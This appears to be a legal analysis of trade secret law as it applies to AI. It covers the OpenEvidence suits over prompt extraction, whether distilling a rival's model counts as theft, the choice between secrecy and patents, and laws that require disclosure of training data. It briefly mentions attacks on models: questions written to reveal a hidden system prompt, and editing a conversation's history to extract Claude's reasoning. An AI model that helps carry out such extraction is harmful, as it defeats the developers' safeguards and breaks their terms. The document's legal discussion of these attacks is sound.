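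An article by two trade secret lawyers (Law Bulletin Media, 2025) sets out the arguments for OpenEvidence and Doximity. OpenEvidence could argue that ordinary users never see the prompt, that its terms of service forbid questions meant to reveal it, and that the company watched for such questions and acted quickly. Doximity could point to *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), in which a federal court in California held that breaking terms of service does not make reverse engineering improper. Camilla Hrdy, a law professor writing for Rutgers in 2025, notes that other courts have treated a knowing breach of such terms as improper by definition.

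No judge decided the trade secret question. OpenEvidence dropped its trade secret and copyright claims against Doximity and kept its claim for breach of contract, which survived a motion to dismiss. After Doximity bought Pathway, OpenEvidence moved its dispute with Pathway into the Doximity case. OpenEvidence settled the second suit, against Veracity Health (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025), and the last suit ended in October 2026 (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026). OpenEvidence may have thought its trade secret claims were weak, or it may have preferred not to argue in court about what exactly was secret.

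The Veracity suit was closer to distillation. OpenEvidence alleged that Veracity had asked more than 600 carefully chosen questions to build a similar model. OpenEvidence did not claim trade secret theft in this suit, and Steptoe suggests this was because anyone who asks a question can see the answer.

### Is distillation theft?

A developer can distil a rival's model without breaking into a server. In *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, the trade secret lawyer Tishler (2026) found no published ruling on whether this breaks trade secret law.

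An owner who sued would have to show that it had a secret and that the copier used improper means to get it. The model's weights and training methods qualify as secrets, but the copier sees only the answers that the developer sells to customers. One theory is that the secret is everything the model learned at great expense, which the developer offers only through controlled access. The opposing view is that the copier bought a product and studied it, which federal law expressly permits.

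The closest precedent for a distillation case is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). A company used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The appeals court for the southeastern states accepted that anyone could look up a single quote, but held that gathering so many by machine might be improper, and compared it to photographing a factory from the air. Tishler thinks a court could easily extend this reasoning to distillation. A defendant would surely argue that the bot was piecing together a database that already existed, whereas a distiller collects answers that the model writes on request.

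OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models. A customer who violates this restriction can be liable for breach of contract, but the contract does not bind anyone else. If a Chinese developer distils Claude and releases the weights, an American start-up that downloads them is not bound by the developer's contract with Anthropic. The start-up could be liable under trade secret law if it had reason to know where the model's abilities came from, but Tishler doubts that this rule fits weights that anyone can download.

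How a developer gains access to a model may matter more than the terms of service. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The legal treatise that the judges followed in the Du Pont case lists fraudulent misrepresentation among the improper ways to obtain a secret. A customer that used its real name to distil a model would have a better defence.

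Distillation is also hard to prove, because developers use other companies' models to check their own, and both activities involve sending many questions and recording the answers. In court in 2026, Musk admitted that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models and said that using other AIs to validate one's own was standard practice. His admission means that a strict ruling against distillation could hurt American developers as well as Chinese ones.

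The American government has taken a firmer view than the courts. In April 2026 the White House accused China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. In November two House committees issued a joint report, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The report attributes much of China's apparent progress to abilities extracted from American models and recommends penalizing those who extract them (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) reports that Chinese developers are using distillation more widely, which could weaken American limits on chip sales.

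Congress has not yet changed the law. In the student opinion article *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) urges it to pass H.R. 8283, a bill against the theft of AI models. The AI Cyber Defense Act, which two House members proposed in October, would direct the government's standards agency, NIST, to define a distillation attack and write voluntary guidance on preventing one. Johnson (2026) explains in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would have to distinguish such attacks from ordinary sharing among open-model developers. One sponsor, Pat Harrigan, told Johnson that rivals can stay six to twelve months behind for 5 to 10 percent of the spending. Most measurements of the best open-weight models suggest a shorter lag.

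The Entity List names foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on it over distillation. Anthropic had meanwhile stopped users from editing a conversation's history, a technique that helped them extract Claude's reasoning. Burger predicted this kind of response in 1974, writing that without legal protection companies would spend more on guarding their secrets themselves, and that small ones would find it hardest to afford.

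### Secrecy first, then a patent

A company may want to keep a process secret for as long as possible and patent it only when a rival gets close. American law has long tried to prevent this. In 1946 the judge Learned Hand wrote that an inventor "must content himself with either secrecy, or legal monopoly". Congress rewrote the patent statute in 2011, and some lawyers thought the new wording had relaxed the rule.

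The chemical company Celanese made the artificial sweetener Ace-K by a secret process and sold it in the United States for more than a year before applying for patents on the process. It then tried to use the patents to block imports by a Chinese competitor. In *Celanese v. International Trade Commission* (2024), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, ruled that the sales made the patents invalid, even though nobody could have learned the process from the sweetener.

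The maker of the catalyst in the earlier example would therefore have one year from its first American sale of the resulting chemical to apply for a patent on the process. After that, it would have to rely on secrecy. The same reasoning probably covers a company that sells answers computed with a secret algorithm, though Celanese sold goods. An older ruling, *W. L. Gore v. Garlock* (1983), held that one firm's sales of goods made by a secret process do not stop another inventor from patenting the process. The 2011 law gives the firm that kept the secret some protection through prior-user rights, if it had used the process commercially for at least a year before the other inventor applied.

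### Patents on machine learning

An AI developer may be unable to get a patent. Since the *Alice* ruling, companies have struggled to patent ideas that merely run on a computer, and the Federal Circuit applied the same test to machine learning in *Recentive v. Fox* (2025). Recentive Analytics held patents on using machine learning to schedule live events and to decide which television programmes to broadcast where. It did not claim to have improved machine learning itself. The court ruled that applying ordinary machine learning to a new kind of data is not enough for a patent. In December 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

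The US patent office has been more welcoming. In August 2025 it told examiners to reject a claim as ineligible only if it was more likely than not ineligible, and not to treat a step as mere thought if a human mind could not practically perform it. The following month, in *Ex parte Desjardins*, a panel that included the office's director, John Squires, overturned a finding that a method in a Google DeepMind patent application was only an abstract idea. The method trains a model on new tasks without losing its skill at old ones. The office later made the decision a binding precedent for its own staff.

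Courts do not have to follow the patent office's policy. An applicant can patent a training method and then lose the patent in court after competitors have read the description. Steptoe adds that pressure to write more specific claims may force applicants to reveal details they meant to keep secret. Even a valid patent on a training method is as hard to enforce as one on a chemical process. For many training methods, the realistic choice is therefore still between secrecy and open publication.

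### When the law requires disclosure

Governments sometimes take away the choice between secrecy and publication. American law requires pesticide makers to give the Environmental Protection Agency data on health and environmental safety before they can sell a product. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on such data. In 1978 Congress allowed the agency to show much of this data to the public and to rely on it when considering other companies' products. Monsanto sued, arguing that the government was taking its property.

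In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property for which the government must pay. Whether it had to pay depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978 the statute promised to keep such data confidential, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. Before 1972 the law made no such promise, and after 1978 Monsanto knew the new terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell. Even for data from the protected years, Monsanto could seek compensation but could not block disclosure.

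xAI made a similar argument against a California law that took effect in January 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover, among other things, where the data came from, roughly how much there was, whether copyright protected any of it and how the developer cleaned it. The law has no exception for trade secrets. xAI argued that it took the company's property and forced it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had not shown that its datasets or cleaning methods differed from its competitors'. A company that wants to prove it has a secret may have to reveal something about it.

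Other laws make more room for secrecy:

- The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. They must also document how they trained and tested the model, and give regulators the documents on request. Regulators have to keep trade secrets confidential. Steptoe reports that in March 2026 the EU adopted recommendations for an itemised list of the copyrighted works used in training.
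- Colorado's AI law, as the legislature passed it in 2024, did not require developers to disclose trade secrets.
- California's law on the most advanced models, from 2025, lets developers remove trade secrets from their published safety documents. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can, and keep the full version for five years.

In 2025, the EU's highest court decided a case in which a company had cited trade secrets to avoid explaining an automated credit check. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract after the check. The judges ruled that the customer was entitled to meaningful information about how the system had reached its result, though not necessarily to the algorithm. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a secret, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interest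 in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that companies can use trade secrecy to hide bias or poor decisions, so judges and regulators should not take secrecy claims at face value. Under their proposal, if a system's errors fall unevenly across social groups, its operator would have to explain why or disclose more. Regulators could limit sensitive details to certain readers or release information in stages. Cofone and Strandburg think companies can usually disclose the characteristics of their training data and the main design settings without harming innovation. This is more plausible for a description of a dataset than for a short training trick.
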